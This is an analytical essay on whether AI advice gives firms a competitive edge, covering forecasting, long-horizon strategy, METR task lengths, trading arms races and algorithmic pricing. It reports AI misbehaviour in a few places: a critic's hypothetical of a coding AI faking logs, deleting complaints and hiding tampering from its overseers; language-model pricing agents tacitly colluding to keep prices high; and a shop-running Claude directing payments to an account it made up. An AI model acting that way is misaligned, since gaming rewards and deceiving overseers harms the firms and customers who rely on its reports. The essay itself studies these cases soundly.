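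They also used each fund's distance from a centre of AI expertise, which affects how easily it can hire AI specialists. If distance affects results only through AI, the difference between near and distant funds shows AI's effect. That assumption is debatable, since funds near such centres can probably hire better people of every kind. Demirer and colleagues instead compared each adopter with a similar developer from a year earlier, because many developers who seem not to use AI today may be using it privately.

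### Whether non-users are losing their place

There is no good evidence yet that companies that use AI advice are displacing those that don't, outside a few markets for digital goods. But AI use is spreading. *A.I. Adoption in America* (2024), which uses a survey from before chatbots arrived, found that just under 6% of US firms used AI. On a newer Census Bureau question, the share recently rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures cited in the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026) and Alex Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026). McKinsey's figure is much higher, at nearly nine in ten, partly because more than a third of the respondents whose company size it reports work for very large companies, while most US firms are tiny.

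Almost all of this rise must come from companies that started using AI. If none had started and no new companies had opened, more than a fifth of the non-users would have had to close within eight months to raise the share from 18% to 22%.

New companies could still be taking customers from established ones. *AI as "Co-founder"* (2025) found that after ChatGPT's release, about five more new firms per quarter appeared in each high-AI area than otherwise expected. The increase came entirely from small firms, while fewer large ones entered. This fits the evidence of start-ups needing less outside capital, but opening a business is much easier than taking customers from an existing one. In the app stores, new products as a group have not attracted more use than before.

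The clearest case of displacement is in stock images. Goldberg and Lam, cited by Demirer and colleagues, found that AI greatly increased the supply on one marketplace and crowded out established sellers. AI makes the images themselves, so these sellers are losing to cheaper pictures rather than to rivals with better judgement. Software suppliers are also losing some sales. Among McKinsey's respondents, 32% said their organisation had decided not to buy at least one product or feature that it could build itself with AI.

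A trial could test directly whether shops with an AI adviser take sales from shops without one. Researchers would randomly choose some towns, then randomly give the adviser to half the shops in each. Shops in the remaining towns would serve as the comparison. Suppose the assisted shops sell 10% more than the comparison shops. If the unassisted shops in the chosen towns sell 10% less than the comparison shops, the adviser has only moved customers from one shop to another. If they sell as much as the comparison shops, the gain is real growth, and shops without AI can carry on as before.

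## Long-range strategy and forecasting

A shop that cuts its prices learns within weeks whether sales rose, but a company that enters a new industry may wait ten years to learn whether it chose well, and by then many other things will have affected its profits. *AI will change the world, but won't take it over* (Barak and Edelman, 2022) argues that AI's advantage shrinks as this wait grows. It responds to the fear that AI systems with their own goals will take control from people.

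### The two firms

Barak and Edelman compare people who use "short-term" AI with "long-term" AI that sets its own strategy. They think a contest between unaided people and AI is the wrong one to consider, because people will have powerful AI tools by the time anyone builds an AI that can plan years ahead. A goal is short-term if people can judge the result on its own merits, as with a chess game or a design for a bridge. Raising a company's market value over ten years is a long-term goal, because nobody can assess the strategy with confidence until the company has carried it out.

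In one thought experiment, one firm has a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other consists entirely of AI. An AI adviser in the first firm can simulate a decision's effects and explain its recommendation in measurable terms, such as selling a product at a loss to gain market share. The AI chief executive of the second firm could follow a strategy that has no short explanation, like a queen sacrifice in chess that works only because there is a good answer to every reply. The owners would have to trust it blindly, perhaps for years, before they saw any benefit.

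Barak and Edelman see little or no evidence that such strategies work outside games, and they doubt that a sensible board would take the risk. They think the AI chief executive would have at most a small advantage. But they don't expect unassisted people to keep up, and they think an AI engineer may well dominate a human engineer who has no AI tools. Their argument therefore leaves most of the case for taking AI advice intact, but it counts against the later step, in which competition forces people to hand over strategy as well.

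### Why foresight runs out

Their main reason is that the future becomes harder to predict the further ahead one looks, until the best methods do no better than a simple rule. Weather forecasts, for example, become random about 15 days ahead because the atmosphere is chaotic. Barak and Edelman cite the advice of Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, to skip questions that simple rules can answer and questions that nobody can answer, because effort helps most with the questions in between.

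The Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting accuracy, shows how this works. For a yes-or-no question it is:

(p − o)²

where p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who gives a bill an 80% chance of passing scores 0.04 if it passes and 0.64 if it fails. Answering 50% to everything always scores 0.25. If the true chance of the event is q, the average score for a forecast of p is:

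(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

A better forecaster can reduce the first term. The second is uncertainty that no forecaster can remove with the evidence available.

Suppose events happen half the time, and the available evidence moves the true chance above or below 50%. An ideal forecaster moves their estimate the full distance from 50% to the true chance, and an ordinary one moves it half that distance.

| How far the evidence moves the chance from 50% | Ideal forecaster | Ordinary forecaster | Difference |
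|---|---|---|---|
| 40 points | 0.090 | 0.130 | 0.040 |
| 20 points | 0.210 | 0.220 | 0.010 |
| 10 points | 0.240 | 0.2425 | 0.0025 |
| 5 points | 0.2475 | 0.2481 | 0.0006 |

Each time the evidence becomes half as informative, the ideal forecaster's lead falls to a quarter of what it was. This supports Barak and Edelman's claim, but it doesn't show how many months or years the evidence takes to weaken. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, which found that the best human forecasters, known as superforecasters, could tell which events would happen 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters could at 60 days. Skill therefore still helps at ten months, which is long enough to matter for a company's annual budget.

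One published reply to the essay objects that chaos is the wrong model for economic growth and technology, because these have long followed trends without settling into random variation. A planner could start from such slow changes and work backward to decide what to do now. Barak answered that a fairly simple rule captures the predictable part, while complicated rules are more sensitive to noise. If so, a human chief executive can use the same trend line as the AI. The AI would gain a lasting advantage only if it found slow patterns that people and their own AI tools had missed.

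### Small edges and changing plans

Even a small advantage in strategy could become large over time. If an AI chief executive adds one percentage point a year to a firm's growth, the firm will be about 22% larger after 20 years than it would otherwise have been.

The owners might never be able to tell that the AI was responsible. If luck matters as much as in the earlier example of investment funds, a one-point advantage would take 400 years to detect. Competition could still favour the firm, but its owners would have little evidence to justify handing control to the AI, and its rivals would have little reason to copy them.

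A firm also doesn't have to predict everything to have a good strategy, because it can change its plans. Suppose market conditions drift at random by a typical 10 units a year. A plan fixed for ten years will typically be off by about 32 units (10 × √10) at the end. The typical error falls to 10 units if the firm corrects the plan every year, and to about 3 if it does so every month. An adviser that notices changes quickly can therefore improve results ten years from now without forecasting more than a month ahead.

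This weakens the idea that AI is of little use for long-term goals. But a human chief executive with the same adviser can make the same corrections, so this is a better argument for taking AI's advice than for delegating decisions to it. The argument applies least to decisions that are hard to reverse, such as building a factory or starting a war.

The line between short-term and long-term work is also less clear than the essay suggests. One commenter on the essay points out that scientists pursue decades-long programmes and good software engineers plan far ahead, while many companies focus on the next quarter and many politicians on the next election. An AI that designs a company's software may therefore already be making decisions that have effects for years.

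### Test scores of Swedish leaders

If the ability to process information were the key to leadership, Barak and Edelman argue, leaders would have exceptional test scores. They use figures from Dal Bó and colleagues on Swedish men who took the army's entrance tests:

| Occupation | Average test score, in standard deviations above the mean | Annual earnings, kronor |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 1.2 | 640,000 |
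| Economists | 1.0 | 530,000 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568,000 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926,000 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802,000 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046,000 |
| Mayors | 0.6 | 679,000 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675,000 |

Executives of large companies earn three times as much as doctors but score lower. Barak and Edelman would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above the mean, if this kind of ability were decisive.

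The figures are weak evidence about AI. Medical schools select students partly by academic ability, so doctors' high scores may reflect how they were admitted. Companies also choose leaders for their experience, contacts and temperament. If large companies could identify the best leader in every thousand men, and leadership ability had a correlation of 0.25 with the test, those leaders would match the average score in the table. The top thousandth of a normal distribution averages about 3.4 standard deviations above the mean, so their average test score would be 0.25 × 3.4 = 0.85 standard deviations above the mean. The scores are therefore compatible with cognitive ability being one useful trait among several. Leaders' scores also rise with the size of the company, but they cannot be used to predict how a mind far outside the human range would perform.

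Executives' high pay is ambiguous evidence too. Barak and Edelman think companies that pay so much would already have hired cleverer executives if cleverness helped. A critic replied that high pay suggests an executive's ability greatly affects the firm. Edelman, commenting as benedelman, agreed that this might be the article's weakest point. He said good evidence on intelligence and long-term planning was very hard to find, which made him uncertain about the whole thesis. He also said that even if cleverer executives did better, short-term AI tools might give a human executive the same benefit.

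### Learning from distant rewards

Barak and Edelman also doubted that developers could train AI for long-term strategy. In reinforcement learning, an AI tries actions and learns from the rewards that follow. Suppose the only reward comes after H steps, and each step has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end. The chance of reaching the reward is 0.99^H, which is 37% for 100 steps, 0.7% for 500 and 0.004% for 1,000. With so many steps, the AI has almost nothing to learn from. They wrote in 2022 that reinforcement learning had had very limited success outside games and other simple settings. A company can't go back to an earlier decision and try a different one, as a chess program can.

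Developers have since used reinforcement learning to improve language models at programming and mathematics. This is consistent with the arithmetic, because much of the difficulty can be avoided in these fields. The models start with extensive knowledge from text, so they succeed often enough to learn. They can also notice a mistake and go back. If a model recovers from nine in ten mistakes that would otherwise end the attempt, its chance of completing 1,000 steps rises from 0.004% to 37%. A program also passes or fails its tests within seconds, and the computer can then start again from the same state. Few of these conditions hold for a ten-year corporate strategy.

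One critic thought that AI could acquire long-term goals even if nobody wanted it to plan far ahead. Suppose a firm rewards a coding AI for how well its programs seem to run in the first hour. This would also reward the AI for faking logs or deleting complaints. If the firm discovers the tampering months later and trains against it, the AI may learn to stop, or it may learn to avoid only the tampering that the firm would eventually catch. The second lesson would require the AI to think far ahead. Edelman replied that the firm would bear much of the cost of such an AI, as it does with a dishonest employee, so the firm would act once its profits suffered. He conceded that the objection would be convincing if almost all the harm fell on others.

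### The length of task that AI can finish

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, records how long skilled people take to do tasks, mainly in software. It then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. That length has risen from about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, to at least 16 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its chart in May 2026. This is very fast progress, given that in 2022 Barak and Edelman thought of AI as only a partial substitute for people even at short-term work.

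METR calls this length a "time horizon", but it measures how much work a task takes, not how long the outcome takes to become clear. A programming task that takes a person two days may have tests that run in ten seconds. A president can dismiss a general in a minute, but historians may argue for decades about whether the decision was wise. METR's results are therefore strong evidence about AI engineers and much weaker evidence about AI chief executives. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, a review of METR's original paper, similarly argues that an automatic test of success is the most important condition for an AI to manage a month-long task, and notes that real software work often lacks one.

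A 50% success rate is also too low for most plans. In *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb*, Kirgis (2026) prefers to measure the length of task that models complete 80% of the time, because a 50% chance of completing a six-hour task is of little use when one task depends on another. A chain of four dependent tasks succeeds 6% of the time if each has a 50% chance of success, and 41% of the time if each has an 80% chance. Barak reports in *Thoughts by a non-economist on AI and economics* (2025) that raising the required success rate from 50% to 80% cut the length of task GPT-5 could complete from 2 hours 17 minutes to 26 minutes.

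The exact lengths depend on METR's methods. In January 2026, it estimated GPT-5's at 3 hours 34 minutes on a revised set of tasks, over an hour longer than its earlier estimate for the same model. In a note on limitations, METR (2026) says that other reasonable ways of timing the human workers could change results by a factor of more than 1.25, and that top engineers would be faster than the people it timed. METR also considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

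Results differ even more between kinds of work. *Where's my ten minute AGI* gives the example of simple computer tasks that took people about two minutes. People completed about 73% of them, while the best AI systems of the time completed a little over 40%. Those scores are old, but they show that being able to do long programming tasks doesn't guarantee competence at much shorter tasks elsewhere. *The “Length” of “Horizons”* suggests that such forecasts have probably spread more unwarranted confidence than knowledge.

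The trend may be more informative than any single value. In *Thomas Kwa's Shortform*, Kwa, one of the researchers behind the measure, stands by a long-run doubling time of six to seven months, which put tasks of a working month (167 hours) at 2030, though he is increasingly worried about the data as models approach the limit of the tasks. Progress has since been faster than that trend. Models were at 16 hours in spring 2026, 3.4 doublings short of a working month. With doubling times of three to seven months, they would reach it between early 2027 and early 2028. Performance on tasks with clear tests may not carry over to strategy. Barak thinks that models can handle only shorter tasks when the work is "messy", as real work is, but he isn't convinced that messiness slows the growth in task length.

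### Barak's later views

Barak, who now works on OpenAI's alignment team, has come to expect very capable AI soon. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), he predicted that AI would be technically capable of most human work ("AGI level") within two to four years, but that its effects on the economy would take significantly longer. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), he still saw AI improving exponentially. He has also suggested that, because people split large projects into pieces that take a day or a month, an AI that can do the pieces may be able to reproduce the work of any number of people over any length of time.

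This fits poorly with the idea that AI is mainly good at short-term work, although dividing a project into pieces doesn't make its result any easier to predict. More recently, Barak has given a different reason why people might stay in charge. He says they can choose how much independence to give AI and don't have to aim for the fastest possible growth. That reason doesn't depend on AI being bad at strategy, but it does require competitors to be willing to give up some growth, which they won't be if the competition argument is right.

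He also says the world beyond the next few years is extremely uncertain. His trust in today's systems depends partly on models not having persistent goals of their own. OpenAI can use one copy of a model to monitor another because each does the task in its instructions, and he wants developers to watch for signs that this has changed.

### AI systems in forecasting contests

Strategy depends on forecasts, which are easier to score than strategy itself. The forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) reported in February that people were still better forecasters than AI models. It projected that AI would pass its general community of forecasters by April 2026 and its selected professionals by mid-2027.

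By July, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems had probably matched superforecasters on its benchmark, ForecastBench. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, explains that the two groups were statistically indistinguishable. A real difference could still go undetected, because luck has a large effect on individual questions. For events that each have a 60% chance of happening, a forecaster who always says 60% averages a Brier score of 0.24, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. It takes about 380 independent questions for that gap to reach two standard errors.

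On 5 September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. Hundreds of entrants forecast events such as the price of Brent crude oil and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. AI systems came first, second and fifth, and people came third and fourth. According to Hindustan Times, Jeffrey Liang, an independent developer in Texas, built the winning bot in under 150 hours with a couple of thousand dollars. It beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

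The cup is weaker evidence of superior foresight than it appears from the ranking. The entrants are not necessarily the world's best forecasters, and the questions covered only four months. The scoring also rewarded entrants for staying close to the right answer for longer, which favours a program that can check the news at any hour. That diligence would be useful to real decision-makers, but it is different from foresight, and an organisation could get some of it by paying more people.

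Some AI forecasters have also made money in markets. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market. That was the sixth-best return in Kalshi's history, out of a large number of traders, so it isn't evidence of what a typical AI user would earn. FutureSearch, a rival company, had gained 6% on $100,000 since June, but a few months is too short a period to rule out luck.

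### Forecasting with an AI assistant

Contests of this kind mainly test AI alone, and the people in them are not all unassisted, since skilled forecasters already use AI for research. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) came closer to comparing assisted and unassisted people. They gave 991 participants six forecasting questions and randomly assigned each person one of three AI assistants. Two used an advanced language model of the time, and the third, for the control group, used a weaker model that gave no numerical forecasts.

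Participants with either advanced assistant were roughly a quarter more accurate than the control group. This is surprising because the researchers had designed one of the assistants to be overconfident and to neglect how often similar events had happened in the past. The trial used only six questions, and one of them had an unusually large effect on the results, so the evidence that assistance helps is stronger than the evidence about which kind of assistant is best.

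Professionals now work with much better systems. Yann Riviere, a forecaster at the start-up Mantic, told Hindustan Times that he treats his company's AI as another professional forecaster whose opinion can improve his own. He thinks human judgement still adds something to multi-year forecasts. He may be right, but competent AI forecasters haven't existed long enough to test his view.

The largest advantage of AI forecasts for a decision-maker may be their low price. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while FutureSearch charges a few dollars for an AI forecast that takes ten minutes. A company could therefore get AI forecasts on hundreds of risks for the price of one human forecast. Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that hedge funds were the quickest to buy AI forecasts, and that the startup Mantic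 has also worked for the British government and a large American company. None of these customers has published a comparison of its decisions with and without AI forecasts.

### The questions a strategist needs answered

A chief executive usually needs to know what will happen if the company does one thing rather than another. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found AI systems significantly worse at such conditional questions than at ordinary forecasting questions. Experts at the institute thought that AI had improved since then but was still behind the best human forecasters.

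Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead. Suppose an AI correctly forecasts that companies which replace their chief executive next year will have lower profits the year after. Boards often replace executives because a company is already in trouble, so the forecast doesn't show that replacing one lowers profits. An AI could try to separate the effect of the replacement from the effect of the existing trouble by making a forecast for every combination of other relevant facts. Ten yes-or-no facts give 1,024 combinations, which is far too much work for a person but would cost a company little to compute.

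Nobody can check such answers against the real world, because only one of the alternatives ever happens. Researchers at the institute are therefore using Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilisations. They can load a saved game, change one decision and replay from that point many times to see what difference it makes. As with military wargames, success in the game may not carry over to situations with real people.

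Long-range forecasts are also hard to check because the outcomes arrive too late. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes asking FutureSearch's system whether the rate of colds in the United States would halve by 2040. In five minutes, the system gave a 7% chance and sensible reasons, such as the number of different viruses and people's reluctance to take regular precautions against a mild illness. In principle, researchers could train an AI only on old texts and test it on events that have since happened, if they can prevent the leaks of later information that spoil back-tests of trading.

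Forecasters with a good record can also be less accurate in a field that is changing in an unusual way. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. Skilled forecasters usually start from how often something has happened before and adjust slightly, which works badly when the past is a poor guide. Some experts suspect that the underestimates are a single run of related errors rather than the result of a flawed method. Either explanation is a reason for leaders planning around AI to give these forecasts less weight.

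### AI in charge of a shop

The closest thing to Barak and Edelman's all-AI firm has been very small. *Project Vend* (2025) describes an experiment that year in which Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs let a version of Claude run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers, while people did the physical work. The shop lost money over about a month. Claude sold metal cubes for less than they cost, was easily talked into discounts, and for a time told customers to pay into an account it had made up.

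Anthropic later gave the shop newer models and better tools, and it mostly stopped losing money. Anthropic also added a second AI as chief executive, but this had little apparent benefit. These models are well behind the current ones, and many of the customers were Anthropic employees who enjoyed testing the system's limits.

The early losses don't support Barak and Edelman's theory about long horizons, because selling below cost is a failure at the kind of short-term decision they expect AI to master. The later improvement doesn't refute the theory either, since a shopkeeper finds out within days whether a price is too low. The experiment also had no comparison shop run by a person, with or without AI advice. A closer test of the two firms would randomly assign many small online shops to a human manager with AI advisers or to an AI manager, give both groups the same budget, and follow them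 for several years.

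## What happens when every competitor has an AI adviser

If a trial found that one kind of shop did better than another and every owner switched to it, all the shops might be better run, but none would have an advantage over the one next door. Similarly, most of the measured gains from AI advice are gains over people without it, so a competitor cannot count on keeping them once rivals take the same advice.

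### Why both sides pay and neither gains

Economists often model a contest with a formula that compares the two sides' strengths. In one common version, a side with decision quality a beats a side with quality b with probability:

P = a² / (a² + b²)

Suppose AI advice raises decision quality from 1.0 to 1.3. A side with the advice then wins 1.69/2.69, or about 63%, of contests against a rival without it. That is close to the 65% to 67% implied by the average gain in the meta-analyses. If the rival takes the advice too, both have a quality of 1.3 and each wins 50%, the same as when neither had it.

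Neither side can then stop alone. Suppose the winner gets £100 and the advice costs £5. One side's average takings, after paying for any advice, are:

| | Rival without advice | Rival with advice |
|---|---|---|
| Without advice | £50.00 | £37.20 |
| With advice | £57.80 | £45.00 |

Each side is £7.80 better off with the advice, whatever its rival does. Both therefore buy it, and each averages £45 instead of the £50 it would average if neither did. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off.

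The square in the formula is an assumption about how much quality matters. With an exponent of 1, luck plays a larger part and the advised side wins 57% of contests. With an exponent of 10, it wins 93%. Two equally advised sides still win half each, but refusing the advice reduces a side's chance of winning far more when the exponent is 10.

A side that was ahead can end up worse off when everyone adopts an AI adviser, even if the advice is free. In several experiments, advice helped weaker performers most. If the stronger side starts at 1.3 and the weaker at 1.0, and an adviser lifts both to 1.6, the stronger side's chance of winning falls from 63% to 50%. It might wish the adviser did not exist, but if it alone refused the advice, its chance would fall to 40%.

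In a larger field, competition may not push every firm to adopt an AI adviser. Suppose ten equal firms compete for the £100, and each firm's chance of winning is its squared quality divided by the sum of all ten squares. The first firm to adopt raises its chance from 10% to 15.8%. The fourth would gain slightly less than 5 percentage points, which doesn't cover the £5 cost, so only three firms adopt. If the cost were £3, all ten would adopt.

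The formula only describes how a fixed prize is divided, so it leaves out benefits to others. Customers may get cheaper or better products even if no firm gains on its rivals. But contestants who improve equally may get no better results, as in correspondence chess, where nearly every game is now a draw.

### Trading races worth £2 each

Stock markets show how much rivals will spend to avoid falling behind. When the price of an asset changes in one place, offers to trade it elsewhere are briefly out of date. Fast traders rush to accept these offers while the people who made them rush to cancel them. Everyone sees the same public signal, so the advantage goes to whoever reacts first.

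Aquilina, Budish and O’Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading “arms race”*, measured these races using nine weeks of messages to the London Stock Exchange from autumn 2015. Unlike ordinary market data, the messages include failed attempts, so they show the losers as well as the winners.

The winner of a race most often beat the first loser by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. An average share in the FTSE 100 index had 537 races a day, roughly one a minute, and races made up about 22% of trading volume. Each race was worth about £2, and a fifth of them lost money for the winner when measured a second later. Across a hundred shares, the races were worth about £107,000 a day. The researchers estimate that such races are worth around $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets.

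Firms pay for microwave links, undersea cables and space next to exchanges to win these races. Six firms had 82% of the wins and 87% of the losses, so they spent much of their effort beating each other. Their profits came largely from slower traders, who made 58% of the out-of-date offers that the racers accepted.

Slower traders can still stay in business. The races cost investors about 0.5 basis points, or £5 for every £100,000 traded. A pension fund that trades a few times a year can pay that and ignore the races, but a firm that makes its living from quick trades has to compete in them.

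These programs follow simple rules and act too quickly to take advice, so the study is evidence about arms races rather than about judgement. No firm can safely slow down alone, but the study suggests that an exchange could end the races by collecting orders for a short interval and processing them together. A lead of a few microseconds would then be worthless. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending the races would cut investors' trading costs by 17%.

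### Petrol stations with pricing software

In some markets, all the competitors can gain from AI at once, at their customers' expense. Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) inferred which stations used it from sudden changes in how each station set prices. Stations that chose the software might have differed from the rest in other ways, so the researchers relied on adoption decisions at brand headquarters, which depend less on conditions at any one station.

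The working paper by Assad and colleagues reports these changes in margins, the difference between a station's price and its costs:

| Local market | Change in margins |
|---|---|
| One station, which adopts | No increase |
| Two stations, one adopts | No change |
| Two stations, both adopt | +28% |

If the software had helped mainly by predicting demand better, a station with no local rival should have gained too. The pattern fits softer competition, in which rivals undercut each other less. Clark and Ershov, two of the researchers, say only that adoption "may have softened competition". Average margins in a market don't show whether one station took customers from the other.

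*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) uses a simulated market to show how faster reactions can keep prices high. Four firms sell similar products that each cost 1.00 to supply. If each firm chooses the best price for itself given the others' prices, each charges 1.33 and earns 0.08 per round. If they all charge 2.05, they sell 22% less but each earns 0.20 per round.

At the higher price, one firm could cut to 1.50 and earn 0.34 until the others respond. Suppose they respond after one round and everyone returns to 1.33. After three rounds, the firm that cut its price has earned 0.34 + 0.08 + 0.08 = 0.50, compared with 0.60 if it had left the price alone. Price cuts are profitable only if rivals are slow to notice them, and software that checks prices all day detects them quickly. Prices can then stay high without any agreement between the firms, which economists call tacit collusion.

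A decision can also be better for a firm because it softens competition. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) cites a study in which managers with high cognitive skills preferred to keep prices up, while less skilled managers started more price wars and earned less. An AI adviser that talked managers out of price wars would raise profits without making their firms any better at serving customers.

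A firm that earns more by charging more does not displace its rivals. Its higher prices make it easier for them to compete, including those without AI. Fish and colleagues also cite evidence that markups grew faster at firms that adopted AI pricing. The reason could be more skilful pricing, weaker competition, or better firms adopting AI first. Only more skilful pricing would clearly help adopters take market share.

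### Language models that set prices

Before language models, Calvano and colleagues showed in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020) that simple learning programs could keep prices high by punishing price cuts for a while and then returning to the higher price. But these programs need long training, and competitors can exploit them.

Language models need no such training. Fish and colleagues told them to maximise long-term profit, without mentioning cooperation or price wars, and pairs of models soon charged more than the competitive price. The result also held with GPT-5.2, a much newer model. To find out why prices were high, the researchers rewound some sessions and replaced a model's written reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars. The model then charged substantially more, so reasoning about avoiding price wars was one cause.

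The effect depends on who is competing. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, compared several markets, mostly using versions of the open model DeepSeek-R1:

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two models told to value long-term profit | 22% |
| One with a long-term goal, one with a short-term goal | 10% |
| Two with unequal access to price data | 7% |
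| Two of different sizes | 21% |
| Three with long-term goals | 36% |
| Five with long-term goals | 3% |

Using models from different companies doesn't reliably bring prices down. Lee put the cheapest models from four providers into the simulated market and found no significant difference overall between mixed markets and markets with a single model. In the mixed markets, Google's Gemini did most to raise prices but earned less than Claude and DeepSeek, which charged slightly less and took more of the sales. OpenAI's model earned the least.

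*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI seller that lost its advantage when its rival used the same system. Two sellers offered identical products, and the cheaper one made every sale. A language model that saw summaries of its past results earned 71% to 72% of the profits against four standard learning programs, mainly by undercutting them before they adapted. When two copies of this system competed, prices fell towards cost and customers got nearly all the benefit.

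A different set-up in the same market produced the opposite result. When models saw the full history of prices, including their rival's, and set a new price every round, two of them kept prices high. Universal adoption can therefore wipe out sellers' gains or raise them, depending on what each AI system can see. All these experiments compare AI systems acting alone, and a manager who approves each price might be slower to retaliate when a rival cuts its price.

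### What keeps an edge alive

A firm can stay ahead if its rivals can only get weaker advice. The research organisation Epoch AI reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had trailed the best closed models by four months on average since January. Its earlier estimate was three months. *How far behind are open models* suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

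If better models raise decision quality by 30% a year, then under the contest formula a competitor whose model is always four months ahead wins about 54% of contests, and one whose model is always eight months ahead wins about 59%. This advantage is systematic but far from decisive. Most competitors don't face even this gap, because they can subscribe to the same closed models.

Some systems are not for sale. Epoch AI lists Google DeepMind's AI co-mathematician, from May 2026, as unreleased. Governments can also cut off access, as the American government did when it barred Anthropic from military work.

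A few months may matter more in hacking, where one undiscovered flaw can give an attacker access to a whole system. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimates that open models lag closed ones by six to seven months in cyber capabilities. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes this gap as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to prepare before similar capabilities spread without the same safeguards.

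People with a weaker adviser may not realise that they need a better one. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, Claude models bought and sold belongings for 69 employees in December 2025. In a parallel experiment that participants didn't know about, some had the large model Opus 4.5 and others the small Haiku 4.5. VPN Central's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment* reports that Opus earned sellers $2.68 more per item and saved buyers $2.45. Both differences are more than a tenth of the average deal, which was about $22. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*, people with the weaker model didn't know they were losing out. People who don't notice a loss have no reason to switch advisers, so the other side's advantage can last.

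More computing power can also help, because it lets an adviser examine more options. But rivals can buy it too, and the gains may be small, as they were in the British persuasion experiments.

Private data are harder to copy. In the trading races everyone sees the same signal, so any profit goes to the fastest trader. A retailer that knows what its customers bought last week has information a rival cannot get by subscribing to the same model.

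Skill in using AI also made a large difference in the chess and start-up studies, where everyone had access to AI. But the start-ups learned much of that skill from case studies, so a firm's lead may last only until its methods become common knowledge.

### When similar advice makes a competitor predictable

Competitors may get similar ideas even if they use AI advisers from different companies. *IDEAFix* (2026) asked models from several providers for creative solutions and found that their ideas were similar and leaned heavily towards digital technology. Prompting could make individual ideas more unusual, but it did not remove the overlap. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) found that spreading users across providers did not restore the variety lost when people rely on AI. The size of the effect is still debated, and *How Strong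 Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) re-examines the case that models give homogeneous answers to open-ended questions.

When competitors act on similar ideas, they divide the same opportunity and each earns less. If ten firms follow the same suggestion into a market worth £100 million, each gets £10 million on average. A firm that finds a £30 million market and has it to itself does better, even though that market is smaller.

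A rival can use a similar AI model to predict a competitor's choice only if it can ask much the same question, with much the same facts, and the competitor usually follows its own model's advice. Suppose a convoy can take any of ten equally safe routes and the enemy can ambush one. If the planners choose at random, the enemy guesses correctly 10% of the time. If an AI recommends the same route in 60% of its answers and the planners always follow it, an enemy with a similar AI can guess correctly 60% of the time. If the planners follow the AI half the time and otherwise choose at random, the enemy can guess correctly 35% of the time.

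The planners can bring the risk back to 10% by asking the AI which routes are acceptable and then drawing lots among them. They lose little by this when the routes are about equally good, but much more when one is far better than the others. The advice is also harder to guess when the AI has facts that the enemy doesn't, such as that a bridge was recently repaired.

A rival may not need the same model. Bichler and colleagues wrote a fairly simple formula that favours recently profitable prices and raises prices cautiously. It reproduced the final prices of their undercutting system more closely than any other method they tested. They fitted it to the system's records. A competitor might not have those, but could try something similar with published prices.

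A predictable competitor can also make a profit. Bichler and colleagues paired a language model with a program that always undercut its rival's last price. The model learned to exploit this pattern and took most of the profit. They also paired it with a program that raised its price after every sale and lowered it after every round without one. The model began matching that program's price in the third round, and by the twenty-first both were charging the maximum and splitting the profits about equally.

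## What human judgement still contributes

When rivals all take similar AI advice, a person who only passes it on adds nothing. To improve on the AI's decision, a person has to have information the AI lacks or notice when it has made a mistake. Accuracy aside, an organisation also needs people to decide what it wants, and may need someone to answer for the result.

### Private information

Decision-makers often have facts that nobody gave the AI. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) measured the value of such facts in an experiment with 227 professional radiologists. The radiologists assessed some chest X-rays with no other information, some with an AI's predictions, some with the patient's clinical history, and some with both. The AI had been trained on about 250,000 X-rays but did not have the clinical history, which included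 the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The researchers compared each assessment with the combined opinion of five specialists.

The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists could see its predictions, their estimates moved about 18% closer to those predictions, but their accuracy did not improve on average. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI was confident that a disease was absent and reduced it when the AI was uncertain, and these effects roughly cancelled out. Seeing the clinical history, by contrast, reduced the radiologists' average error by 4%.

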